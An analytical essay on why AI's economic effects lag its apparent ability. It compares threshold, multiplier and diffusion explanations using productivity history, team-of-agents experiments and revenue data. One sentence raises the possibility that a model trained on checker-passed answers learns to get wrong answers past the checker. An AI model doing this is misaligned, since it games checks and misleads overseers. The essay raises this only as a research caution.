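Coordination added many rounds of reasoning. A single agent needed about seven per task, and the teams needed between 11 and 44. Doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of rounds. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications and found that the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. They did not measure in this experiment whether the larger teams built better software. Large teams of agents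 need a hierarchy, as large firms do, because the number of pairs that might need to talk grows much faster than the team. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

The fixed computing budget makes the comparison fair, but it also limits what we can learn about copying. A team of four had to share the budget that a single agent would have had to itself, whereas a firm using cheap copies can afford to give each one a full budget. The average budget was also only 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial, which is tiny for agents that now work for hours. The results show that dividing a job has drawbacks, but they leave open how much a well-funded team of late-2026 agents could add.

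When computing *is* scarce, the value of extra copies again depends on how many mistakes they share. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares a vote among many short attempts with one agent that spends the whole budget thinking. In its worked example, the vote does better if the correlation between the attempts is 0.2 or less, and the single agent does better if it is 0.5 or more.

### Work that has to wait

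Amdahl's law also gives the most that speed can add. If a share *f* of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

times faster. With *f* at 20% and *s* at 100, that is 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or 4.8 times. An infinitely fast AI would only bring it to five.

Suppose a firm spends eight weeks designing a product and two weeks waiting while customers try it. An AI that designs a hundred times faster cuts the project from ten weeks to two weeks and about half a day. Waiting now takes up 96% of the time, so an even faster AI could save at most another half day. The same limit applies to a chemist waiting for a reaction to finish or a builder waiting for a permit.

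Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but many projects can still run side by side. With enough customers, the firm could test a thousand designs in the same two weeks. Copies stop helping when each test has to build on the one before. Ten such rounds take twenty weeks, however fast the designer works and however many copies of it there are. A more competent designer might need only five rounds and finish in ten weeks.

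Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most valuable work outside programming is of this kind. He disputes the idea that AI could become good at everything by improving itself inside a data centre. He thinks that skill comes from practice on real problems, and that nobody can simulate customers' reactions to a new product because those reactions don't exist until somebody offers it to them. He compares this with a twelve-hour board game in which the plans he spends weeks preparing are useless after five minutes.

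Reed warns readers that some of his claims are "bombastic", and much of his case is intuition. Firms' records of past purchases must be some guide to what customers will buy next. But an agent running a business still needs answers from customers, and it has to wait for them just as a person would.

### How many copies can run

Running AI faster and running more copies of it use the same chips, so hardware that runs a thousand copies at normal speed can run at most a hundred at ten times that speed. At any given time, the available chips therefore limit the total amount of work AI can do, which is *N* in the formula for AI's value.

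Greater competence also takes up chips that could run more copies, because larger models need more computing for every word. Brown and colleagues compared two Llama models, one nearly nine times the size of the other, using the same total amount of computing. The small model did better on mathematics problems by making more attempts, but the large one nearly always did better on competitive programming, with fewer attempts.

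A low price per task can also mislead, because an unreliable worker needs many attempts for each success. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and checking is free and perfect, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on the FrontierCode test. At that price, a worker with a 50% success rate costs about $13 per success, and one with a 1% success rate costs $672. If a person paid $60 an hour also has to spend ten minutes checking each attempt, the figures rise to about $33 and $1,672.

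Long jobs make this worse because each attempt costs more and is less likely to succeed. Fable 5.2 costs $44.70 per task at its highest effort setting, so with a 1% success rate, each success would cost $4,470 before any checking. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful for short tasks with automatic checks, and least useful for the long projects that would give an agent some independence. As token prices fall, more attempts become affordable, which provides a natural experiment on what extra copies are worth.

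The limited supply of chips would also make a sudden change more gradual. If a small gain in competence made it worthwhile to run hundreds of millions of agents, firms would first bid up the price of existing chips, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. The jump that the threshold explanation predicts would then be spread over those years.

### When copies amount to a new skill

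Some of these results don't fit the multiplier explanation well. In the software experiment, 250 attempts and a set of tests turned a model that fixed 15.9% of the problems into a system that fixed more than any rival could in one attempt. The software's owner doesn't care how many attempts failed, and could reasonably say the system has an ability the model lacked.

The formula for repeated attempts shows how this happens. Suppose a firm runs a thousand independent copies with a perfect checker, and all its problems are equally hard.

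| Chance that one copy succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 1% | over 99.9% |

In the top two rows, a worker ten times better brings nearly ten times as many successes. By the bottom row, the system almost always succeeds. Yet in every row, a test of a single copy would show it failing at least 99% of the time. So copying can itself create a threshold, roughly where one copy succeeds once in *k* attempts, and adding copies lowers that threshold.

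Real thresholds of this kind must be much less sharp, because problems differ in difficulty and checkers make mistakes. Copies also help only if each one has some chance of succeeding. Brown and colleagues tried eight models from the Pythia family on the competitive programming problems, and none solved any in 10,000 attempts.

A defender of the multiplier explanation can reply that no copy has become more competent, and that the missing skill comes from the checker, because whoever wrote the software tests already knew a lot about what a correct fix would do. I think this reply works, but it limits the explanation to tasks that lack a good checker.

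That leaves out mathematics, where proof checkers are close to perfect, and much of programming. It still covers most of running a business, where the only full check on a decision is to make it and see what happens, and every failed attempt costs money.

Copies can also make later models more competent. Developers can let a model attempt a problem many times, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The next model may then succeed on its first attempt at problems that once took hundreds. Stroebl and colleagues point out that this works only as well as the checker. If wrong answers pass, the next model learns from them too, and may improve more at getting wrong answers past the checker than at doing the work.

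## Could AI be good enough already, with only time lacking?

If the too-early explanation is right, the trainee accountant is already good enough, but her firm has yet to adapt. AI's effects should then keep growing as firms and households adopt the existing technology, a process economists call diffusion.

### Electric motors and computers

The first central power stations opened around 1881, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that the productivity gains came only in the early 1920s, about forty years after the first stations opened.

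David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe what happened in between. In a steam-powered factory, long rotating shafts and belts carried power to each machine. At first, owners used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, which saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then do without the shafts, move the whole plant into a lighter, single-story building, and arrange the machines in the order that work passed through them. Most put this off for years because their old plants still ran and replacing them didn't pay.

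Factories then changed quickly, with electricity's share of their power rising from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

If the too-early explanation is right, firms that add a chatbot to their existing routines are like factories that used a new electric motor to turn their old shafts. But the precedent does not cleanly support this explanation, because electricity itself was also improving. David and Wright note that its price fell substantially only after 1914–17, as large regional power stations took over from small ones. Hourly wages also rose 50 to 70% relative to other prices in the decade to 1920, when mass immigration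 from Europe ended. This gave factory owners another reason to reorganise. David linked only about half of the acceleration in productivity to electric motors.

Computers followed a similar course. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987 (Yoram, *Solow's computer age quote*). US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then nearly twice as fast for roughly a decade, and Solow told the *New York Times* that computers now showed up in the statistics. Delay is one possible reason they hadn't shown up earlier. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several others, including that computers weren't really everywhere, since they made up a small share of the economy and of its equipment.

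It is hard to say whether AI should spread faster or slower than these did. It reaches users over internet connections they already have, so nobody has to put up a building first. But old factories eventually wore out and had to be replaced. David warned that a firm's data and routines don't wear out, so age never forces anyone to replace them.

### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how a useful technology can lower measured productivity at first. To use the technology, firms must spend money and working time on new procedures, retraining staff and reorganising records. National statistics mostly don't count the results as output, because nobody sells them.

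Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each bring in $100,000 of sales a year. For two years, it takes ten of them off their ordinary work to put its records in order and write procedures for AI agents. Then the ten return to their ordinary work, and the new procedures let everybody produce 15% more.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the new procedures at cost |
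|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 0 | $115,000 | $115,000 |

The statistics show productivity falling by 10% in year 2, although the firm has produced as much as before. In year 4 they show a 28% rise, but output has really risen by 15%. Even the 15% slightly overstates the firm's productivity gain, because part of it is an ordinary return on $2 million of investment that the figures left out. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, tracing a J shape.

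For a whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

*s* × (growth of unmeasured capital) − *u* × (growth of unmeasured investment),

where *s* is the share of income that the unmeasured capital earns, *u* is the share of output that goes into unmeasured investment, and both growth rates are relative to the rest of the economy. Early in a boom, the investment grows fast while there is little capital to earn anything, so the error is negative. Later the investment levels off while the stock is large and still growing, and the error turns positive. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official level.

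The J-curve fits almost any disappointing number, which weakens it as a defence of the too-early explanation. A firm in year 3 of its reorganisation has poor figures, and so does a firm whose AI doesn't do much. To tell them apart, one would have to look for people working on a reorganisation, since the first firm has ten of them.

### Patel's challenge

Dwarkesh Patel thinks this history doesn't apply to a worker that is as good as a person. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he borrows a question from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy straight away. These immigrants can start work without anyone having to rebuild a factory for them.

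AI workers of the same quality should be even easier to hire. They could read a firm's messages and documents in minutes and absorb whatever its other AI workers had learned. They would also remove much of the risk in hiring. Employers find it hard to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but with AI they could hire another copy of a worker that has already done the job well. Patel therefore blames firms' slow adoption of AI on the abilities it lacks, above all learning on the job.

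Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought the researcher had missed that it isn't worth building a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A person picks such things up from a few remarks by a colleague.

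Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* shows how much this kind of fitting can matter. In its example, a bakery's five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, spend about 6% of their time checking food quality by eye. A camera system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to set up. The article estimates that 80% of such visual tasks could technically be automated, but only 23%, measured by pay, were worth automating. This could support the too-early explanation, since the technology exists and only has to get cheaper to install. But a system that could learn the bakery's standards in a morning, as a new baker does, would cost very little to install. Some of what looks like slow diffusion may therefore be AI's lack of competence, as Patel says.

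A reader's comment on Patel's essay suggests that copies could make up for slow learning. An AI may need a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but tens of thousands of copies gathering experience together would still learn it faster. This works for jobs that thousands of firms do in much the same way, but not for one laboratory's slides, because there is only one such laboratory.

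The too-early explanation doesn't require present AI to be as good as a human employee, a claim Patel has a good case against. An electric motor was a poor substitute for a steam engine in a factory built for steam, but it transformed manufacturing once owners built factories for motors.

### What AI companies earn

Patel's other argument is that AI companies earned too little. He thinks firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI workers of human quality, and he wrote that AI companies' revenue was ten thousand times lower than that.

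That overstated the gap even then. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue of the two largest developers at $30 billion a year at the start of 2026. If the world's knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, a figure within Patel's range of "10s of trillions", the gap was a factor of a thousand.

The gap has narrowed since. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion through November, according to *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). The total of about $131 billion is more than four times the figure at the start of the year and about 1/230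 of $30 trillion.

| | Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $105 billion |
| October–November 2026 | about $131 billion |

Run rates make a growing company's revenue look higher than it has actually been. Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate (Dina (2026), *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), and OpenAI's was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole payment and OpenAI counts only its own share, so adding their revenues together mixes two measures.

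It is also unclear whether the growth will continue. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's rate hadn't changed in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Ehsan notes that Anthropic has warned investors that its growth may slow sharply. Still, Anthropic is planning for much more business. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), the company has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure.

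Revenue is also a doubtful measure of how good AI workers are. If competition pushed the price of an hour of $60 work down to a dollar, AI would earn its maker a dollar, however good the work, and Patel himself expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce. He could answer that if AI could really replace people, firms would bid up the price of scarce chips until it came close to the value of the work, and either the AI companies or the chipmakers would collect the trillions. I don't see this happening at a few dollars a task, so low revenue is evidence that present AI can't simply replace office workers. But it is weak evidence about how much firms could gain from AI after reorganising around it.

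### Replies to Patel

Patel had addressed that last point in an earlier essay, where he argued that existing systems would not transform the economy if all progress stopped. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, calls this "simply wrong". He expects people would over time build around what the models can do, instead of giving up when a model doesn't fit a job designed for a human.

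Mowshowitz also points out that hardly any firm has put as much effort into preparing an AI for one job as goes into training a person. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, and many employees in other fields take years to bring in more than they cost. He thinks firms are sensible to hold back while models improve so fast, since whatever they build around the present model may soon be out of date. If so, rapid progress helps to delay diffusion, and firms would start to make that investment once progress stalled.

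Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees with Patel that mass automation of office work would require better models. But he doubts that learning on the job is the main thing they lack. He thought the models of 2025 failed on most useful tasks because they were bad at working as agents or got confused.

Ethan Mollick, who studies management at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Bitter Lesson versus the Garbage Can* (2025) that organisations are much messier than their documents suggest. He describes research by Ruthanne Huising in which teams of employees mapped how their own companies worked and discovered that much of it had never been designed. An AI might therefore read all of a firm's files in minutes and still not know how the firm works, because it would learn only what somebody had written down.

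This reply supports Patel's view about as much as it weakens it. New employees face the same unwritten rules, and they cope by watching, asking and making mistakes, which is the skill he says AI lacks. Mollick suggests that firms may not need to explain the mess at all. If they can describe a good result, an agent trained on results may find its own way to it. That could work for a sales report, but it is harder to see how it would work for a decision that only looks good or bad a year later.

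In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) attributes the delay to the fact that much of American output comes from government and the industries it subsidises, which won't adopt AI quickly or use it well. He adds that these sectors tend to grow as a share of the economy, because other sectors get cheaper as they become more productive. Like Yudkowsky, he also points to slow approvals, arguing that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would hold up new drugs even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for them.

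Cowen says his view doesn't rest on pessimism about the technology. He thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did, and guesses that it will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. But his argument explains why AI's effects would be slow at any level of competence, which isn't quite a claim that the present level is enough. If the Faculty Senate sets the pace of adoption, a better model won't speed it up, and more time with the present one may not either.

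New firms can adopt a technology without first having to change old habits. David found that the best electric factories appeared first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco and transport equipment, because those industries were building new plants anyway. If only old habits are holding AI back, firms founded in the last two years and designed around AI agents should be pulling far ahead of older competitors.

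### When better AI meets more resistance

*When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) presents a model in which one obstacle grows as AI improves. The too-early explanation may suggest instead that obstacles shrink with time.

Doctors in the model earn a fee for each review, such as reading an X-ray and writing the report. AI that helps with a review saves them time, and they still collect the fee. AI that can do without the review takes the fee away. The doctors' gain from adopting AI is therefore

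*s*(*q*) = *B*(*q*) − *θx*(*q*),

where *q* is how capable the AI is, *B* is what its help saves them, *x* is the number of reviews it replaces, and *θ* is their profit on a review. AI has to be better to replace a review than to help with one, so the savings come first and the losses later. In the authors' numerical example, scaled here into dollars, help with a report saves $25 and a review earns a profit of $50:

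| Reports AI can help with | Reports AI can do alone | Doctors' gain per case |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | +$2.83 |
| 50% | 16% | +$4.57 |
| 84% | 50% | −$3.97 |
| 98% | 84% | −$17.64 |

Doctors favour the technology at first and oppose it once it becomes good enough to work alone. If they influence which uses of AI insurers pay for, but not how many reviews the rules require, AI is used in fewer cases than would be best for patients. As the AI improves, the benefit patients would get from its use in one more case keeps growing. Adoption may still rise, but it falls further behind what the technology could do.

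This is a theoretical model, and Fooken and colleagues don't attribute motives to real doctors. They do note that in 2020 two American radiology organizations told the FDA that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that reads scans without a physician's confirmation. The organizations cited safety, and they may well have been right. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, does pay for an AI exam that diagnoses a diabetic eye disease without a physician's review. The effect also depends on how doctors are paid. Danish hospital doctors receive a salary, so they don't directly lose a fee when AI reads an X-ray.

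If the model is right about even some professions, Patel can't infer from slow adoption there that AI lacks abilities, because AI would meet the most resistance in the work it could do best alone. The model also makes "too early" a slightly misleading name, because waiting won't remove this obstacle, although a change in how insurers pay doctors might.

### What the figures on use can show

The number of firms that use AI is a poor measure of its impact. Brookings cites a survey in which fewer than 6% of American firms used AI-related technologies, though those firms employed 18% of workers. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the share today is certainly much higher. But any such count includes both firms that pay for one chatbot subscription and firms that have rebuilt their business around agents, and the difference between them is what matters here. A similar count in 1910 would have included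 most factories that had electric motors, whether or not they had been reorganized around them.

The time between a model's release and its use is more informative. Anthropic's coding agents may have become good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to You and Bye. The company's revenue run rate more than tripled in the following quarter. Customers who respond within months can't be very slow to notice a useful product, at least in software. That counts against the crudest version of the too-early explanation, in which firms haven't got round to trying AI. It doesn't count against the subtler version, in which firms can buy a tool quickly but need years to reorganise around it.

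In medicine the steps take longer. The FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and its use spread after Medicare began to pay for it in 2001. Large studies later found that it hadn't made diagnoses more accurate, as Fooken and colleagues recount. So a technology can also spread widely without achieving much.

AI is still too small a part of the economy for productivity figures to settle the matter, even though they measure results. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole market for generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year, about a thousandth of the world economy. If users get $4 of value for every dollar they spend, the total is 0.4% of world output. If that built up over three years, it added a little over a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. The effect in the United States may be several times larger, but US productivity growth often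 changes by a full percentage point from one year to the next for other reasons. Triplett's point about computers applies again, and the J-curve could also be hiding part of the gain.

A strong rise in productivity would be just as hard to interpret. Better models, wider use of old ones and a data-centre building boom could each cause it, and all three are happening at once.

### Freezing the model

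In principle, we could tell the explanations apart by freezing the model and seeing whether its impact keeps growing. This would hold competence, *c*, fixed in the formula from the first section, *V* = *a* × *N* × *v*(*c*). If the too-early explanation is right, the value of AI should keep rising for years, because *a*, the share of suitable work that firms have arranged for AI, is small and still growing. If either of the other two is right, the value should soon level off, because a frozen model can't cross a threshold of competence or do better work in each copy.

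The number of copies, *N*, would keep growing as companies installed more chips, and on the multiplier explanation this growth alone raises the total value AI adds. The fair measure is therefore the value AI adds per unit of computing. If that value rises while the model stays the same, firms are learning to use it.

You and Bye expect revenue to pass a version of this test. They think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. They also think that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and benchmark scores keep rising until then, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stopped. Patel's earlier essay implies that growth would stop well short of transforming the economy. Both could be right, because a trillion dollars is a small part of what knowledge workers earn.

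Nobody has frozen AI models to see whether their impact keeps growing, since no leading company is going to stop improving its models to find out. The nearest substitute is to follow an old model after newer ones appear, but its users leave for the newer ones, so its impact shrinks even if it had potential left. A real freeze would remove that reason to leave, and if Mowshowitz is right, firms that now hold back because next year's model will be better would begin the slow work of reorganising around this year's.

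What exactly one froze would also matter. Better tools around the same model, such as cleaner access to a firm's records, can make the agent more competent, and that could reasonably count as either progress or adoption. The test also has to measure results. Someone who tracked only the use of the mammogram software after 2001 would have seen it spread every year and wrongly concluded that it was a success.

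## Which observations would tell the three explanations apart?

Freezing the model would hold competence fixed while adoption grew. Two other tests also change one factor and leave the rest alone: a firm can run more copies of the same model, or it can switch to a better model without spending more. To work out what each explanation predicts, the formula for AI's value needs one refinement, because ten times as many copies rarely produce ten times the value:

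*V* = *a* × *N*ᵇ × *v*(*c*).

As before, *a* is the share of suitable work that firms have arranged for AI to do, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a unit of work at competence *c*. *N* is now the number of copies, all running at the same speed, and *b* measures how much extra copies help. Doubling the copies doubles the value if *b* is 1 and adds nothing if *b* is 0.

Measuring AI's economic contribution at a single point in time can't tell the explanations apart. Suppose AI adds $100 billion a year. If firms have set up only 5% of the suitable work for AI, the same models could add $2 trillion at full adoption, as the too-early explanation would suggest. If firms have set up 50%, full adoption would bring only $200 billion, and AI's main limitation must be a lack of competence.

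### An invented example

As an example with invented numbers, if the multiplier explanation is right, value might be proportional to competence and to the number of copies raised to the power *b*, where *b* is 0.7. Ten times as many copies would then produce about five times the value (10^0.7 ≈ 5), while 20% more competence would produce 20% more value.

On the threshold explanation, let usefulness follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, with a nearly flat start, a steep climb and a flat top:

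*v*(*c*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(*c* − 1.2))).

The 20 sets how steeply usefulness rises with competence, and the 1.2 sets the competence at which usefulness reaches half its maximum. When competence rises from 1.0 to 1.2, usefulness rises from 1.8% to 50% of its maximum, about a 28-fold increase. On the too-early explanation, adoption rises from 5% to 25% without a new model, and value rises fivefold.

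Fivefold growth in AI's value could come from either the tenfold rise in copies or the wider adoption, so we could not distinguish them from that growth alone. Even 28-fold growth could come from about 115 times as many copies of an unimproved model.

The threshold may also be hard to recognise from growth rates. Suppose AI would be worth $1 trillion a year at full usefulness, but is worth $650 million at a competence of 0.83, $18 billion at 1.0 and $500 billion at 1.2. Each 20% gain in competence multiplies the value by about 28, but only the second would attract wide attention. Anyone who expects a threshold of this shape should therefore look for very fast growth in AI's value while that value is still too small to matter. A sharper threshold, such as a legal permission requirement, would not produce this early growth.

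### More copies of the same model

In the formula, having ten times as many copies multiplies the value by the same amount whichever explanation is right. The test can help tell the explanations apart if *b* depends on competence. If there is a competence threshold, *b* should be close to zero below it, because extra copies mostly produce more work for people to check, and much higher above it. If the multiplier explanation is right, *b* should be about the same for a weak model and a somewhat better one. The experiment therefore needs at least two models that differ in competence.

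To test how much parallel work adds, Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, proposes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* giving larger and larger populations of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period matters because research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and over a longer time the slowdown would look as if the extra copies weren't helping. Trammell writes that hardly anyone has studied this question.

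Early results suggest a low *b*. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent by 21% on one programming problem but did no better on a task much like the one Trammell suggests. If scores were proportional to value, *b* would be about 0.14 on the first task and zero on the second. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building software, using two models at two effort levels. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

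Teams do better partly because they use more computing. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in an organisation with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all copies of the model. With eight specialists, its score on a test of difficult mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. But across their tests, one agent with the same number of tokens recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gain, though it took about three times as long. The same arrangement lowered the scores of two models without this training, each on 12 of 16 tests. *b* therefore depends on whether a model has learned to work with others, as well as on how good it is alone.

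Measuring *b* may not require huge teams. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) starts from the formula that converts correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones, and lets the correlation shrink as the team grows. If the correlation between *n* agents is *k* × *n*^(−*β*), a large team is equivalent to about *n*^*β* / *k* independent agents when *β* is between 0 and 1, and never more than 1/*k* when *β* is zero. Thirty small models that debated hard multiple-choice questions were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents. Thirty that reconsidered their answers to mathematics problems without seeing each other's were equivalent to about six. Their *β* was 0.25, so ten times as many agents would produce less than twice as many distinct answers. (When counted by how often the agents were right or wrong together, this team also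 hit a ceiling.) The formula, fitted to teams of five or fewer, predicted results for up to thirty agents with an average error of at most 12%. It is unknown whether such small pilots also work for agents on week-long projects.

Kim and colleagues found that teams help less as the single agent gets better, which is the opposite of what the threshold explanation predicts. But a test score can't go above 100%, so a team has little room to improve on a strong agent, whereas a firm with good agents can always give them more customers. The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of parallel agents can raise AI's abilities dramatically (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). If *b* turned out to be low at every level of competence, that would support Naam and weaken the threshold explanation, which predicts that adding copies helps once the model is good enough.

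### A better model at the same price

Developers often release a better model without raising the price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model scores 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, up from its predecessor's 10.3%, at the same price per token. A firm could test the three explanations by swapping one model for the other, changing nothing else, and measuring how much more it earns or saves. The higher score shows that competence rose, and the three explanations predict different effects of that rise on value.

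Measuring how much competence rose requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has one. One popular measure, the task horizon, is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, put it at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If competence is proportional to the horizon, that update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, progress looks more like a straight line.

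Lewis's point makes it hard to tell a threshold from a multiplier, because stretching the scale of competence enough around 1.2 turns the logistic curve into a straight line. The two sides would have to agree on a scale before the test, or do without one and look for a discontinuity, a jump well above a measure's earlier trend. Looking for a discontinuity requires only dates and something worth measuring. Lewis thinks money is the least bad choice of measure.

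*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses success rates to study whether AI suddenly masters narrow groups of tasks ("crashing waves") or gradually improves at nearly all of them (a "rising tide"). It draws on more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers about whether a manager would accept an AI's output without edits. In this data, an AI that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length succeeds at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. With the slope the paper calculates from METR's data, the second figure would be about 34%. The more steeply success falls with task length, the more a small improvement in AI changes the outcome for tasks near the limit of what it can do. Newer models had improved by about the same amount at every length, which the paper interprets as a rising tide.

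This is good evidence against sharp thresholds in success rates, at least for self-contained tasks with short written answers, but weaker evidence about value. The translation firm needed people until its machine's error rate fell below 2.6%, however smoothly the rate fell. Somebody may still have to check every output after AI's success rate rises from 60% to 70%.

### More time with the same model

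Better organisation can get more out of the same model, which fits the too-early explanation. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 difficult research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved eight (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organisation that explored different ideas and had a team check each promising answer solved 18 (78%).

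This doesn't show that firms could more than double the value they get from AI by reorganising, since the set of problems is small and mathematics is easier to check than most office work. A fair comparison would also hold the computing budget fixed, because a gain from running the model for longer would belong to *N*. The equivalent test in business would follow firms that keep one model for several years and measure the value they get per dollar of computing.

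### What would count against each explanation

Controlled tests of whole firms are rare, so most of the evidence will come from signals that anyone can observe. One is autonomous revenue, the money an agent earns from real customers when no person makes its business decisions. Another is the automation rate, the share of real paid projects on which an AI's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

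| Signal | Against the threshold explanation | Against the multiplier explanation | Against the too-early explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the copies of one model | Value rises as steeply for weak models as for better ones | Copies of a weak model add almost nothing, and copies of a slightly better one add a great deal | Copies add little even in firms that have reorganised |
| A better model at the same spending | Value rises only in step with competence, release after release | Value rises many times over within months | Value rises many times over in firms that changed nothing else |
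| One model used for years | Value per dollar of computing keeps rising several-fold | The same | Value per dollar of computing soon levels off |
| Autonomous revenue | It grows steadily as models improve | It stays near zero through several better models, then takes off | It stays near zero where no law or habit stands in the way |
| Longer task horizons | The automation rate rises a little with each increase | The automation rate stays flat for years, then leaps | Clients keep rejecting the work because it is bad |
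| New firms designed around agents | They pull far ahead with present models | The same | They do no better than their older competitors |

Some cells are the same for the threshold and multiplier explanations because both attribute AI's small effects to competence. A model that becomes far more valuable with use counts against both. Telling the two apart requires comparing models of different competence, and observing a single model for a long time won't help.

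How much an observation counts as evidence can depend on context. For example, an agent's failure to make a profit is evidence against the too-early explanation if the agent has a bank account and customers but sells at a loss, but not if it earns nothing because no bank will open an account for it.

### How much one observation should count

A signal is useful to the extent that it is more likely on one explanation than on the others. Suppose a new model comes out at its predecessor's price, and within six months firms that have changed nothing else get ten times the value from it. Say the probability of seeing this is 0.4 if the threshold explanation is right, 0.05 if the multiplier explanation is right and 0.1 if the too-early explanation is right. (It isn't 1 for the threshold explanation, because this particular model might not cross the threshold.)

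The likelihood ratio, which is one probability divided by another, is then 8 for the threshold over the multiplier and 4 for the threshold over too early. For somebody who began with equal belief in all three, the probability of the threshold explanation becomes

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05 + 0.1) = 73%.

The too-early explanation falls to 18% and the multiplier to 9%.

The probability of no jump is 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9 under the three explanations, so one release without a jump lowers belief in the threshold only from 33% to 24%. Five such releases would lower it to about 5%, provided that each was a separate test with the same odds.

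Many of the figures people argue about have a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, fast growth in AI companies' revenue is likely under all three explanations, because models, copies and adoption are all increasing. Several signals together can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Three independent observations, each with a ratio of 8, would have a combined ratio of 512. But if task horizons, automation rates and revenue all rose because of one new model, they would be closer to a single observation.

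The probabilities are guesses, and people will disagree about them. Each person should at least write theirs down before the result is known, because afterwards it is easy to decide that one's own explanation predicted it.

### Thousands of small thresholds

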